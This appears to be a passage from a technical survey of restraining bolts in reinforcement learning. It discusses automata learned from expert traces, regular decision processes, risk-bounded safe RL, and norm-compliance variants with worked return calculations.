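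In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) replace the hand-written formula with a DFA learned from an expert's runs. The expert can do the task and classify its own runs as good or bad, but it cannot describe the task. The bolt's sensors turn each run into a trace of fluent configurations, and an algorithm builds a DFA that accepts all the good traces and none of the bad ones. The bolt then rewards a new agent when the DFA accepts its trace. The traces do not include actions, so the expert and the learner can have different abilities. In the Minecraft-like game, for example, the expert teleports to each resource, while the learner has to drive there.

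Many automata fit any finite set of labelled traces. The researchers prefer small ones, which they expect to generalise better, and use Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*. L* queries a teacher about whether particular traces are good and builds a candidate automaton from the answers. The teacher then checks the candidate. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a trace that the candidate misclassifies, and L* builds a larger automaton. If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the minimal DFA in time polynomial in the DFA's size and the length of the longest counterexample.

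The target is unknown here, so a program simulates the teacher from the recorded runs. It labels a queried trace "bad" if it is among the recorded bad traces and "good" otherwise. It approves a candidate that classifies every recorded trace correctly, and otherwise returns a recorded trace that the candidate misclassifies.

These answers describe the rule "anything except the recorded bad traces". L* therefore moves towards that rule, and it generalises only if some smaller automaton happens to fit the data first. In the corridor, with one good trace, "badge, none, lab", and one bad trace, "lab", running L* by hand gives a three-state automaton that rejects only the one-step trace "lab". An agent could wait a step, enter the lab without using the badge reader, and still satisfy the automaton.

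Suppose the bolt gives a reward of 1 at every step where this automaton accepts, on top of the agent's own reward of 1 for entering the lab. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the lab has a discounted return of 1, and the expert's route has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever has a return of 10, so the optimal agent never enters the lab. Two traces are very few, and the researchers stress that the method needs enough good and bad traces.

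For a learned bolt, the theorem applies only to the learned automaton. If the independence condition holds with that automaton's state as q, the agent can learn an optimal policy for the learned rule. The condition may hold for the learned automaton but not the true one, or the reverse, because their states store different information.

A link to the expert's actual task needs a bound on the errors. Suppose that, whatever policy the agent follows, the two automata disagree about acceptance with probability at most δ at each step. Each policy's return then differs by at most rδ/(1 − γ) between the two rules, so a policy that is optimal for the learned rule loses at most

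2rδ / (1 − γ)

on the true one. In the corridor example δ is 1, because the learned automaton accepts at every step of the shuttling and the true one never does. De Giacomo and colleagues call their automaton an approximation and give no bound. Recorded runs alone would not supply one, because they cover what the expert did, while the learner goes wherever the learned automaton gives rewards.

To test the method on Breakout, Sapientino and the Minecraft-like game, the researchers wrote a target formula, played an easier version of each game and used the formula to label the runs. They then trained a learner on the harder version and checked its policy against the original formula. The learner succeeded in all three games. The researchers could check this only because they already had the formula, which the method is meant to do without.

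### Automata that remember what the agent needs

The minimal automaton for a rule tracks only what matters for the rule, which is too little in the five-state world. Another line of work chooses automata by how well they predict the world. Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced regular decision processes in 2019. Only the rewards may depend on the history in an NMRDP, but in a regular decision process the next-state probabilities may too, if they depend on it through properties that a finite automaton can track. Adding that automaton's state to the current observation gives an ordinary MDP.

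An agent with a bolt observes the pair (q, s). Let m be the state of a further automaton that reads the agent's own past pairs and actions. The agent's process is regular if there is such an automaton with

P(q′, s′ | all earlier pairs and actions, q, s, a) = P(q′, s′ | m, q, s, a).

This is Sinha and Mahajan's property P2 with m added to the agent's summary of the past, and it is weaker than the independence condition. A policy on (m, q, s) is therefore optimal by the 2019 definition, but a policy that observes the fluents may do better.

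The five-state world is regular, because m needs only one bit, for "passed through A". The bolt does not have to send anything extra. The party with a single lasting guest is also regular, because m needs to record only whether the robot has already served wine without breaking the rule.

Breakout with a ball is probably regular too, because the wall has finitely many configurations and the agent can tell from each bounce which brick has gone. But a wall of 4 × 5 bricks has 2²⁰ configurations, so m might need about a million states. A task in which a robot gets slightly unreliable hints about a guest's age can be non-regular.

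The agent isn't given m, so it has to learn m from experience. One way is to learn a reward machine for partially observable tasks, as Toro Icarte and colleagues first did from traces in 2019, since a perfect machine makes the same kind of prediction. Their method searches among machines with a limited number of states for one that makes the next observation as predictable as possible on the recorded traces. With a bolt, the agent could treat q as one of its observations and learn a second machine as its own memory, while the rule-giver's formula stays the same.

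Alessandro Ronca and De Giacomo proved in 2021 that an agent can, with high probability, learn a near-optimal policy for a regular decision process in time polynomial in parameters that describe the process. The learning time depends heavily on how easily the automaton's states can be told apart. If "left" at C succeeded with probability 0.51 after A and 0.49 after B, the agent would need thousands of visits to C to detect that the route matters.

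*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) pairs the state of an MDP with the state of an automaton that recognises violations, and trains two policies on the pairs, one for the task and a backup that minimises the probability of a violation. Before each action, the method estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk is above a limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The limits add up to at most the total risk ε that the designer allows, so ε = 0.05 split evenly over 100 steps gives a limit of 0.0005 per step. If the starting states are safe enough and the estimates are right, the probability of ever breaking the rule stays within ε. The agent may know the transition probabilities, estimate them, or learn the risks directly.

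The reward-based bolt does not provide this guarantee, but the guarantee requires the state to determine the automaton's input. Suppose the rule in the five-state world is that g must be true by the end, and the agent can choose up or down. The estimated risk of going left at C then depends on how the agent explored, as the Q-learning estimates did. If the state included m, the estimates would be right for either route.

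### Restatements in work on norms

The most direct successors of the bolt are variants for norms from a group at TU Wien. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) defines the bolt with a labelling function that computes the propositions from the agent's state. The automata read these labels and the agent's action, because norms often forbid an action whatever state it leads to. Theorem 2 states that the resulting NMRDP is equivalent to an extended MDP on pairs, and a corollary shows that optimal policies carry over.

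Both statements are correct. Because the agent's state determines every fluent, they depend only on the result for fully observed rewards, so they are not evidence for the disputed part of the 2019 proof.

Neufeld and colleagues change the bolt to punish violations, because rewarding compliance can fail to make the intended policy optimal. In their example, a merchant earns 50 for gathering a resource and 100 for selling it, and the bolt gives a reward r at every step at which the merchant has kept a ban on cutting wood. With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14 for the merchant to leave the wood alone, but below 59.99 to keep the merchant from lingering in a dangerous area to collect the bolt's rewards for longer.

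A violation formula such as ◇(wood ∧ extract) stays true once it becomes true, so the bolt would keep punishing the agent forever. The group therefore resets the automaton after each violation. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) builds the reset into the extended MDP and analyses it directly, without claiming equivalence to an NMRDP. Its first theorem shows that a policy optimal for every norm minimises the discounted count of violations, in which a violation at step 20 weighs about an eighth as much as one at the start. The method also computes how large the punishments must be, which took about two and a half hours for two norms.

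*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) restores the claim that the NMRDP and the extended MDP are equivalent, but keeps the reset. With the reset, the equivalence fails if the formulas define the rewards. After one violation of the formula ◇(wood ∧ extract), the agent loses r at every later step in the NMRDP, a discounted total of 10r at γ = 0.9, but loses r only once in the MDP with the reset. The extended MDP is still a valid MDP, and a learner can find its optimal policy. It is equivalent to a process whose rewards come from the resetting automaton, and a rule-giver could also describe that automaton with a different formula.

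The 2026 paper also trains neural networks on Pac-Man, with each automaton state as an extra input. In one version, the network receives two successive greyscale frames at a third of their original height and width, while the labels come from the full state of the game. These frames may not determine the fluents, so the problem of hidden fluents can return even though the definition rules it out. One rule forbids eating the orange ghost but allows eating the blue one. Agents without a bolt ate the forbidden ghost 1.82 times per game, and agents trained on images with the bolt did so 0.10 times. When agents with the bolt received a list of game features instead of images, the rate was 0.05 or 0.02, depending on the learning algorithm. The rate may have been higher with images because they lack part of the game state, or because images are harder to learn from.
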